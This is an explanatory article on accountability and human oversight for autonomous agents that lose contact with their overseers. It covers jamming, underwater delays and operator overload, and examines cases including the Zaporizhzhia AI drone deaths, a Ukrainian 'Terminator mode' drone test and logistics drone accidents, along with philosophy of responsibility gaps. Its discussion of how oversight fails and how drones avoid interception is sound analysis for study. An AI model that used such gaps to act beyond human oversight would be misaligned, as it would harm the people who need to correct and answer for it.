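# Accountability and human oversight for autonomous agents that cannot be watched in real time

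## What does it mean that an autonomous agent cannot be observed in real time?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions for some time without further human input. Examples include a drone that searches a stretch of road for lorries, a cargo ship that chooses its own route around a storm, and software that processes a company's invoices overnight. People usually keep some contact with such agents through a video feed, a location on a map or a log. But contact can break, or the agent can act too fast for anyone to follow, and it then continues unobserved. The unobserved interval is the time between an agent's last contact with its overseers and the moment they next learn what it did. It can last half a second or several weeks. The people who must explain any harm the agent does in that time will not have seen it happen.

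The definition can use the word "chooses" even if machines never decide anything and only execute processes, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) insists. Some computer scientists want a stricter definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) says that an ordinary process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal by putting together at run time a course of action that no designer wrote out beforehand. That would exclude some important machines, such as the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, automatic weapons that defend ships at short range. *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) points out that both meet the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon without needing AI.

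### Answering for an agent

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European government, defines accountability as the duty of a person or organisation to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens calls the one who explains the actor and the body that listens the forum, which can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something went wrong, justifies it. The forum then asks questions and may dispute the answers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Transparency is not enough for accountability either, since a drone operator could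 publish every flight log it holds without any particular body being in a position to demand an explanation.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on large language models, keeps this scheme but makes the standards a separate element, since a forum needs something to measure conduct against. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI itself as the actor and finds that too often people cannot question it, let alone sanction it. That leaves people and organisations as the actors, who have to explain the agent.

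An unobserved interval disrupts the first of Bovens's stages. A commander can tell an inquiry what orders the drone carried, but may not know what it did after the link dropped. There is still a duty to explain, but it shifts to why anyone released a drone that they expected to lose sight of.

Moral responsibility and liability are different. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and philosophers usually think it requires control over the act and knowledge of its possible consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment for harm. Suppose an uncrewed ship, out of contact, rams a fishing boat. A court may make the owner pay even if nobody did anything blameworthy, while an engineer who skipped a test may deserve blame that no court ever assigns. The owner is accountable if a maritime inspectorate can require it to explain the collision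 and penalise it for a bad explanation, whether or not the explanation it gives is good.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about control use the idea of a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without approval, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves the system's actions or supervises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these arrangements to the US military policy categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

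The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe who authorises an action, with very little indication of what that person can see. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because an operator picked the target, yet the operator may have no further role after launch. On-the-loop supervision is more fragile because it depends on a working communications link. When a supervised drone flies into jamming, nobody is in or on its loop for as long as the jamming lasts, even if the manual classes the drone as supervised.

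Rules can also limit a machine to less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can run a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision on each attack. Wood and Rebera note that a person in or on the loop may still lack the time, understanding or alertness to step in, and so may fall short of meaningful human control. That standard requires a system's conduct to respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it.

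### Not seeing and not understanding

A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it acted as it did, even if they know what it did. Wood and Rebera give two causes of opacity in large machine-learned models. The models have too many weights and connections for a person to check, and part of the program is set during training, without a programmer necessarily watching. Opacity also depends on the user, since a system that its designer understands may be opaque to the soldier using it.

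Opacity and the unobserved interval can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Wood and Rebera describe a security system, trained on images, that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons nobody can explain. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. That system is opaque but fully observed. A spacecraft far from Earth is the reverse case. Foster describes such craft as following mission plans with contingency branches that engineers laid down in advance, and the communication delay rules out human control. An engineer who has the plan can explain every branch the craft might take but won't know which one it took until the signal arrives.

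These problems need different remedies. Explaining the software better would not help the engineer locate the spacecraft, nor would a better radio help the reviewer find out why the system misread the image. A weapon that used the same image recogniser to pick its own targets beyond radio range would combine both problems. Its users could not foresee which mistakes to guard against, and nobody could halt a mistaken attack once it had begun. Wood and Rebera also mention a system with authority to rewrite its own program as it runs. Events involving such a system are even harder to reconstruct, because nobody can say with certainty afterwards what code was running at the time.

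### How overseers lose sight of an agent

The war in Ukraine has made jamming a familiar reason that operators can no longer observe a drone. A radio receiver picks a faint signal out of background noise, and a jammer transmits on the same frequencies strongly enough that the receiver can no longer detect the signal. A typical drone has two links that can be jammed. One carries commands from the operator and video back. The other carries signals from navigation satellites, which the drone uses to fix its position. Jamming the operator link cuts off the video, though the drone may still be able to navigate. If only the satellite signal is jammed, the operator may see the drone drift off course.

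Overseers sometimes choose radio silence because a transmitter reveals its position to anyone with direction-finding equipment. FlightGlobal, summarising an early-war study by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reports that Russian electronic warfare could jam control frequencies, force drones to land and help direct artillery and missile fire against ground control stations. Staying off the air makes a crew harder to find, but the crew then learns less about its drone.

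Sea water conducts electricity, and a conductor soaks up radio waves; those that carry video fade out within a metre. Schraagen names the underwater world, alongside jamming, as a setting where remote operation is impossible. Sound does travel there, at about 1,500 metres a second. Take a submerged vehicle 150 kilometres from its mother ship:

150,000 m ÷ 1,500 m/s = 100 s

Radio through air would cover the same distance in half a thousandth of a second. If the vehicle reports something odd and the ship answers at once, the order arrives 200 seconds after the event, by which time a vehicle moving at two metres a second has gone another 400 metres. The bigger problem is that sound carries very little data over such distances. At 100 bits a second, for example, a photograph of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, would take 8,000 seconds to send, or about two and a quarter hours. The ship therefore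 gets short status codes instead of pictures. Many vehicles send nothing while submerged and report only when they surface.

Above water, distance limits observation mainly because of the horizon. Radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curve eventually blocks them. A 10-metre mast and a drone flying at 100 metres lose contact at around 50 kilometres, or sooner if there are hills. A relay aircraft or satellite can extend the link beyond the horizon, but the link then depends on the relay. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) concerns this dependence on a commercial satellite internet service. Between planets, relays cannot remove the delay, because it is the time light takes to travel the distance.

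An overseer with a perfect link can also be too slow to intervene. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. In a mass attack it has fractions of a second to fire, so someone watching a flawless video feed would see the intercept only after it happened. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) allows for such cases by exempting certain supervised weapons from its extra senior review if they defend bases, ships and the like against time-critical or saturation attacks by striking equipment.

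Real-time observation can also fail because there is too much for the available people to watch. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Spread evenly, that is about one every 50 seconds, for people who must also validate targets and ration munitions. Drones themselves often still need several people each. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts three to six people for one first-person-view drone, a small craft that a pilot flies through its camera. Anduril, however, advertises teams of drones under a single operator. Software agents can come to outnumber their operators in an afternoon. Someone who starts forty agents before going home is no longer observing any of them, even if every log is complete, because nobody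 is reading the logs.

### Link loss in Ukraine and the pull towards autonomy

Evidence of how often drones in Ukraine lose their operator links is mostly indirect. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reports a late-2024 assessment from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The 45% figure is a poor measure of severed operator links because it concerns long-range drones and covers all electronic interference, including interference with satellite navigation.

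Military units are avoiding jamming by switching to fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a trailing cable and so have no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Units would probably not accept the inconvenience of a cable if radio links worked most of the time. The cable lets a person keep watching, but the drone can go only as far as the cable reaches.

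Autonomy is the other solution. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The study relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have a stake in the technology. Part of the gain also came from needing less pilot skill, but an army would still adopt autonomous navigation for half the improvement.

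Russia has moved the same way with its Geran long-range attack drones. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation because there is no operator link to attack. A month later, according to Murdoch (2026) in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, there were drones that could steer by stored images of the terrain, which makes that jamming less effective. Each step removes something the enemy could interfere with, but none gives Russia a better view of its own drones.

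Accounts differ on how far drones can already operate without a human. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets with no operator. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though the V2U is closest, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes a compromise in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches by itself if contact fails. The expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Overall, help with navigation and target recognition is probably routine, while unaided target selection still seems rare.

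### From authorisation to judgement

Seven points mark the course of an unwatched mission, and people's power over the outcome changes at each.

| Point | What happens | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Someone approves the mission and sets its limits | Everything, including whether it goes ahead |
| Release | Operators launch or start the agent | They can delay, cancel or tighten the limits |
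| Loss of contact | Overseers can no longer follow or direct the agent | Recall and correction end here |
| Action | The agent does what later matters | Nothing, unless contact returns in time |
| First news | Overseers learn that something happened | Rescue, warnings, a halt to similar agents |
| Reconstruction | Investigators work out what happened | Repairs and redesign |
| Judgement | A forum assesses the actors' conduct | Compensation, punishment, rules for later missions |

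The unobserved interval runs from the loss of contact to the first news of what happened. For example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft is carrying medicine to an island. A manager approves the flight on Monday, and ground staff launch it at 9:00 on Tuesday. The satellite link drops at 10:10. At 10:25 the aircraft turns back through airspace where a rescue helicopter is working, and the helicopter has to swerve. The first news comes at 11:40, when the helicopter's operator telephones. The interval lasted ninety minutes, and nobody on the ground could have intervened at 10:25. But somebody, perhaps months earlier, had chosen "return" over "wait" or "continue" as the aircraft's lost-link behaviour, which is what an agent's program makes it do when communication fails.

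An operator loses contact with a weapon at release when radio silence is planned, and at the moment of action when the weapon is an interceptor that fires in a fraction of a second. Schraagen adds that several people exercise control at different points before anyone activates a weapon, and that operators can call some weapons off before impact. The US directive requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from its operator, so a weapon without a link must break off.

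Judgement comes after the event, but expecting it can change what people do beforehand. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective and adds that it is also about prevention and anticipation. A manager who expects an inspectorate to ask about the lost-link setting has a reason to check it in advance.

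## What has happened when unwatched agents caused harm?

Probably the best-documented killing by an unwatched agent took place on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about a dozen kilometres from the front line. Russian drones were attacking petrol stations there, and one dived towards a station, failed to get round a neighbouring building, hit its wall and exploded. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Bubynets tried to run as the drone came towards her and died in hospital.

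Two news reports from the day of the Zaporizhzhia attack described it like any other strike and did not mention autonomy. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported only one death, but added that Ukrainian forces had brought down 58 drones over the city in a day and that the authorities had opened a criminal case for violating the laws of war.

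That came seven weeks later, on 24 August, when the New York Times published the conclusions of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. They believe that Russian operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its onboard software then picked the exact spot to hit, probably the propane tanks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Rzeczpospolita reports a more conditional statement from Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who says this is the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack of this kind if the findings hold up. The Insider's account of her comment omits that condition.

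### How investigators inferred that nobody was flying the drone

Главком's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі*, a Ukrainian news report about a Russian AI drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, describes how air-defence commanders first suspected that software was choosing the targets. They saw that the drones had Nvidia computers and no antennas. Forensic work later confirmed their suspicion.

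Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the American investigation, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six and that none was transmitting. Without a video feed, nobody could have flown it by radio. Someone could still have steered it through a fibre-optic cable, but such a drone carries a spool that investigators would expect to find in the wreckage.

Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna could just be following a programmed route, so none of this means that a machine picked the target. Long-range attack drones have flown to fixed coordinates for years, and in those cases the person who entered the coordinates chose the target.

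The computer narrows the possibilities only a little. It was a Jetson Orin, a small module that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars for robots and machine vision. It can recognise objects in a camera picture in flight, but it would also suit a drone that only navigates by stored terrain images, as the newer Geran drones do. Investigators found such images in the module's memory, which fit either explanation.

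The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its program. They said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying a fixed route would not need this information. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to the New York Times as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects.

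So the evidence that the targeting was autonomous is mostly the code, which outsiders have been least able to check. The American reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. Meduza notes that the article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so some of what investigators say about that drone may be based on similar ones that fell on the city more or less whole. The investigators also work for one side in a war, so their account is not independent.

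Even so, the fatal drone probably had no pilot and was meant to pick its own aim point. Before 6 July, Ukraine had found wrecks with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports that on the day after the strike Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, said Russia had begun adding AI to its cheap Molniya drones. It is much less certain whether the drone had found a propane tank when it hit the wall. Investigators can learn from maps and target lists what the drone could do. To know what it did in its last seconds, they would need a log of what its camera matched, and none of the published findings describes one.

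They got this far partly by luck, because some of the drones were duds and their memory was readable. Russia could make the drones more reliable and their memory harder to read. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), an AI-equipped Molniya that Ukrainian interceptors brought down at Zaporizhzhia already carried a circuit to destroy it if anyone opened it.

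### What the wreckage cannot settle

Somebody decided that propane tanks should be a target, because a recogniser learns such a category only if a person collects or generates pictures of tanks and labels them. People outside Russia cannot tell from the code or a circuit board who made that decision, who approved sending these drones into a city, whether that person thought about the drivers filling their cars, or whether the unit regarded the flight as an attack or a trial. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov on AI-driven V2U drones that attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in the same month. The use of two types of drone against the same sort of target in two cities suggests that the decision was taken above the level of a single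 crew.

The drone made a fairly small part of the decision. People had already chosen a petrol station in a city as the target. The software only had to choose which part of it to hit, and the drone never got there. Its mistake may have changed who died, but an accurate strike on tanks full of propane would also have endangered everyone nearby.

The drone sent nothing back, so the operators could see none of this and probably learned the result from a reconnaissance flight or Ukrainian news. Colonel Serhii Minaev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks Russia is using the attacks to find and correct the software's errors. If so, Russian engineers have to infer the errors from external evidence, much as the Ukrainian investigators did, but with worse access to the wrecks.

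Nobody in Russia has answered for the deaths. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared. Ukraine's criminal case needs a suspect, and even command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, requires a particular commander. Only Nvidia answered questions, telling Gizmodo that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers supply them there. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began.

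People in Zaporizhzhia have adapted to the software. They have stretched nets over hundreds of kilometres of road and set up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping that a program trained on ordinary tanks will not recognise them.

### The test near Bakhmut

Investigators at Zaporizhzhia have the machine but not the people involved. By contrast, a Ukrainian test that became public in June 2026 was disclosed by a man who gave his name and talked freely, but no machine, log or video has come to light.

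Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a setting called Terminator mode, searched a defined area and attacked what their recognition software picked out. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

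People therefore chose the place, the time and the instruction, but accounts of the instruction differ. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "Everything it sees will be killed". Under that instruction, the software did not have to tell friend from enemy or soldier from civilian, because whoever drew the boundary had already assumed that nobody inside it should be spared. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes the drones as looking for enemy objects, which would leave that judgement to the software. Either instruction endangers a wounded soldier or a resident who stayed behind, but for different reasons, so an inquiry would need to question different people in each case.

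Nobody saw the attack, so its result was inferred from later flights over the area by piloted drones. The conclusion was that the ten quadcopters had accounted for "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths.

This is weak evidence. An overhead camera can find a body and a burnt-out lorry, but it cannot easily establish what hit them or when, because artillery and other drones were also active on that part of the front. Footage of the same ground from just before the test would help, but the accounts do not mention any. The numbers are also odd, because if one drone went to each target, seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed, run out of power or hit something that the later flight did not find.

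Kokhanovskyy also did not witness the test, which was run by a Ukrainian unit, according to Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026). The date of the test is uncertain. The disclosure put it about two years earlier, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) gives the date as mid-2024, while the Ukrainian reports place it during a counter-offensive. Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar, so either the reports refer to a smaller Ukrainian operation or the date is wrong.

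### Why the test stayed unknown for two years

The simplest reason is that the army held the test in secret, as РБК-Україна reports. Drone strikes in this war do not usually stay secret for long because units film their attacks and publish the footage, but in this case there was no footage.

There was also no second test to draw attention to the first. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, which Kokhanovskyy said is why nobody used the technology on a larger scale. РБК-Україна also mentions the risk of hitting one's own side or civilians and the amount of planning such a mission needs. If the ban already applied at the time, whoever ordered the test had a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Kyiv has not confirmed that the test happened.

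Kokhanovskyy had reasons to publicise the test. He thinks the rules should change, and he said that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax them. A story about autonomous drones that worked is also good publicity for his current company, which had no part in the test but is building an air-defence battery of 64 interceptor drones. Two people could run the battery, although a person would still give the final command. On the other hand, he was speaking to foreign journalists at an embassy's press event, where it would be awkward to invent a claim that Ukrainians had done something their government says it does not do. The test itself probably took place, but the death toll is less certain.

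Later accounts make this incident sound better established than it is. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the deaths the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. The entry is labeled as AI-written and relies on press coverage of the same disclosure. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases will treat this one as settled.

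Nobody has been held accountable for the Bakhmut test either, and it is hard to see who would demand it. Главком quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno as saying that his drone unit always keeps an operator in control, but his unit had no part in the test. The question in Small Wars Journal is whether the programmer, the commander or the government that permitted the test is responsible, but no one has established that the government permitted it. In the journal's longer August article, Gerald Mako argues that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

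### Cargo helicopters, parcel drones and drone boats

In logistics, nobody intends to destroy anything, the aircraft wreckage is usually intact enough to study, and investigators can question the operator. They can therefore establish the facts faster, though not always in full.

The K-MAX is a helicopter made by Kaman that carries cargo on a line beneath it. Lockheed Martin modified it to fly without a pilot, and from late 2011 the US Marines used two in Afghanistan to keep supply convoys off mined roads. On 5 June 2013, one crashed in Helmand province near the end of a delivery, but nobody was hurt.

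The helicopter was flying itself to a point that its operators had programmed. The Marine Corps investigation found that the helicopter met a tailwind where the plan had assumed a headwind, and began to oscillate. The operators tried to regain control, but the load of roughly 900 kilograms swung more and more until the helicopter hit the ground. The investigators judged that the crash was preventable, because the mission plan had no up-to-date weather report and the operators could have stepped in earlier. The operators were fully on the loop and in contact with the helicopter, but they acted too late to prevent the crash.

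Amazon's case is closer to a period when nobody was watching. On 1 October 2025, two of its MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, west of Phoenix. The MK30 flies beyond its operators' sight and has sensors to detect and avoid obstacles. People had planned the flights but relied on the aircraft to detect a crane in the way.

The second collision is more troubling than the first. The first drone failed to detect the crane. By the time another drone hit the same crane, news of the first crash had either not reached anyone who could stop the second drone or had reached them too late. A human pilot who saw a colleague crash would turn away, but the second MK30 had no information about the first crash unless somebody sent it.

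Amazon paused its flights in the area for a couple of days. It said that its own review had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and it added inspections to look for moving obstacles such as cranes. That response would be odd if the drones were supposed to detect the crane themselves, but it makes more sense if Amazon expects its planners to know the surroundings, in which case people made the mistake before take-off. Amazon's conclusion need not be final, because the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent body that investigates US transport accidents, both opened inquiries.

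US Navy drone boats have caused accidents while people were watching them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a software fault had stalled one boat during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix it, another drone boat rammed it, rode up over its deck and dropped back into the sea. In an earlier accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water but not injuring him. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Navy paused a contract for some of that software. The public learned of the collision from journalists who had obtained video of it.

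These were trials of military boats, but uncrewed cargo vessels will have the same difficulty getting several companies' software to work together. The trials are also a useful comparison with the drones in Ukraine, because people were watching the boats. Watching did not prevent the collision, but it gave them a video and a short list of suppliers to question.

### What the cases have in common

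Except for the boat that accelerated under tow, the machines were doing roughly what people had released them to do. The Zaporizhzhia drone was attacking a petrol station, the quadcopters were searching the area they had been given, and the K-MAX was delivering its load. People had made the most important decisions earlier, when they picked a target category, drew a boundary or went ahead without a fresh weather report. An investigator asking why people died in Zaporizhzhia would learn more from the planning documents than from a perfect recording of the flight.

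Losing sight of the agent seems to have affected how soon the harm was explained more than whether it happened, although five cases are far too few to be sure. The K-MAX and the boats came to harm despite contact with the former and spectators watching the latter. Contact did help investigations start early. Investigators were looking into Amazon's drones within days, while the deaths in Zaporizhzhia took seven weeks to become a public case about autonomy and the Bakhmut test took two years. Somebody must also be able to demand the records. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise had video of the event and still gave regulators an incomplete account.

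Well-documented lethal cases are very rare. Before 2026 the usual example was a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter in Libya, which a 2021 United Nations report said might have attacked autonomously, but Главком notes that nobody confirmed any deaths. The remaining cases are Zaporizhzhia, where one side in the war holds the evidence, and Bakhmut, where the evidence is one man's second-hand account.

The small number of known cases is weak evidence of how often such harm happens. The Zaporizhzhia case became known because some drones failed to explode, and the Bakhmut case because a manufacturer wanted to talk about it. A drone that works properly destroys itself along with its memory, and its makers may have nothing to gain from describing it. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the New York Times that his country had recently tested systems in occupied Crimea that select their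 own targets, and that no civilians died. If those drones had no link to an operator, his claim about civilian deaths can be trusted only as far as someone checked afterwards.

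## Does losing sight of an agent leave nobody morally responsible?

Nobody has answered for the deaths in Zaporizhzhia or near Bakhmut, but someone may still be to blame. An investigator who could question the right officers and read their orders might settle the matter in a week. But some philosophers claim that an autonomous machine can do harm for which nobody would be to blame even if every fact were known. They call this a responsibility gap, where blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it.

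Suppose an army captain orders an uncrewed vehicle to take water and rations to an outpost. An operator starts it at 20:00, and jamming cuts the link at 21:00. When contact returns at 06:00, soldiers at the outpost learn from a local family that the vehicle left its track for a footpath and hit a woman walking to a well, breaking her leg. The vehicle's navigation software learns during use by storing pictures of the ground, each with a score for how easily the vehicle crossed it. Over several weeks it had come to favour pale, smooth strips, which near villages are mostly footpaths. Nobody had programmed it to use or avoid footpaths.

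### The argument for a gap

Ordinary machines rarely pose this problem. As Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains, a manual lists what a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for those effects. If the machine does something else, it has a flaw and the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down the house with a candle has to answer for it, but if the candle explodes, its maker does. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs as follows:

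1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a machine learns as it works, its programmer, its operator and the commander who sent it all lack that control and knowledge.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

Most people already accept the first premise, since they excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning. Matthias supports the second by tracing how programmers gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can check every line. A neural network, a common kind of machine-learned model, is too opaque for that, so its makers can only test it. If it also keeps learning after release, the tests go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error. Finally, a mobile machine may act outside "the observation horizon of its creator",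 who may hear of a fault much later. The supply vehicle's programmer could say that the algorithm worked as designed and that the vehicle's tendency to take footpaths came from the ground it crossed after delivery.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argues that its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong people, or if its choices came from its own experience, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown-up children do. If the aircraft really chooses its targets, blaming the commander means blaming someone for decisions they did not control. Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because punishment requires something that can suffer, though other philosophers disagree about whether machines could ever be. He concludes that armies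 should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why.

### What nine hours of silence add

Sparrow's argument depends on a machine choosing for itself, not on whether anyone is watching. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. Matthias's first example involves no learning at all. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. That is easy to accept when only equipment is lost, but if a person had been in the hole, people would ask who had decided to drive in a sandstorm.

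The lack of a video link strengthens the claim about control. Nobody could stop the vehicle when it turned onto the footpath, whereas an operator with a link might have. But the captain had full control over whether it set off.

Losing contact with the vehicle may count for or against the captain. Blame depends on what the captain could foresee at 20:00, even though nobody knew during the night that the vehicle had left its track. If jamming was common on that route, the captain had to expect that nobody could correct a mistake, and a risk that is acceptable with someone ready to stop the vehicle may be unacceptable otherwise. But earlier silent trips could help the captain, because the vehicle may have used footpaths for weeks without anyone at the depot finding out.

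*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 paper on legislative oversight, calls the delay between authorising an attack and its execution "temporal displacement" and says it lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did. The captain's disclaimer would be true, but it would not answer the charge that the captain should have waited for daylight. A radio link would not change the first or third premise.

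### Tracing the harm back to the release

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have had no real control over the car by then. People still blame the driver, who chose to drink before driving and knew the risk. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back from the harm to an earlier choice.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies the idea to Sparrow's commander, who could have left the weapon switched off and so meets the control condition. But that isn't enough to make the commander blameworthy, since the mechanic who charged the battery could also have prevented what happened. Starting something makes a person blameworthy only if they could see where it might lead. The paper's argument also seems to apply to the vehicle's operator, who pressed the button on the captain's orders and may have known the least of anyone.

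Porter (2021) gives a more careful version in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. Porter grants that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm happens, but argues that those who delegate a task to a machine remain open to moral assessment for the results. They include the person who sends the machine out and the people who designed it, set its limits and approved it. They are not necessarily to blame, but they are if they were negligent or if the purpose of the delegation did not justify the risk to others. The captain is to blame for a night delivery if the outpost had water for three more days, even if every form was in order, but perhaps not if the soldiers there would have run out by morning.

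Tracing needs some foresight, and the two sides disagree about how much. A designer could predict that software which scores ground by ease of crossing would seek out smooth ground, and anyone who has lived in a village knows that villagers walk there, even if nobody predicted that this vehicle would take this footpath. Matthias would not accept such general knowledge. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. But a guarantee is too much to require. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street is responsible for the injuries even without knowing who will be hit. Wood and Rebera likewise say that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous.

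The harder problem for tracing is luck. If two captains send out identical vehicles on identical nights and only one vehicle hits somebody, tracing leads to the same choice in both cases. It supports blaming both captains for taking the risk, but it is less clear that it supports blaming one of them more for the broken leg. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift does. So part of the dispute is whether blame for the risk is enough. It may well be enough for the woman's family, who want to know why an army sent a machine past their village at night when nobody could stop it.

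### Shells, drivers and child soldiers

Artillery officers have long answered for shells that they could not steer or call back. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for machines that are merely unpredictable, but not for machines that choose their own targets. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, suggest that the people behind a system stop being responsible for it only when it can choose its own ends. By that standard, the supply vehicle is much closer to a shell than to Sparrow's aircraft, because people had set its purpose even though it chose its own path.

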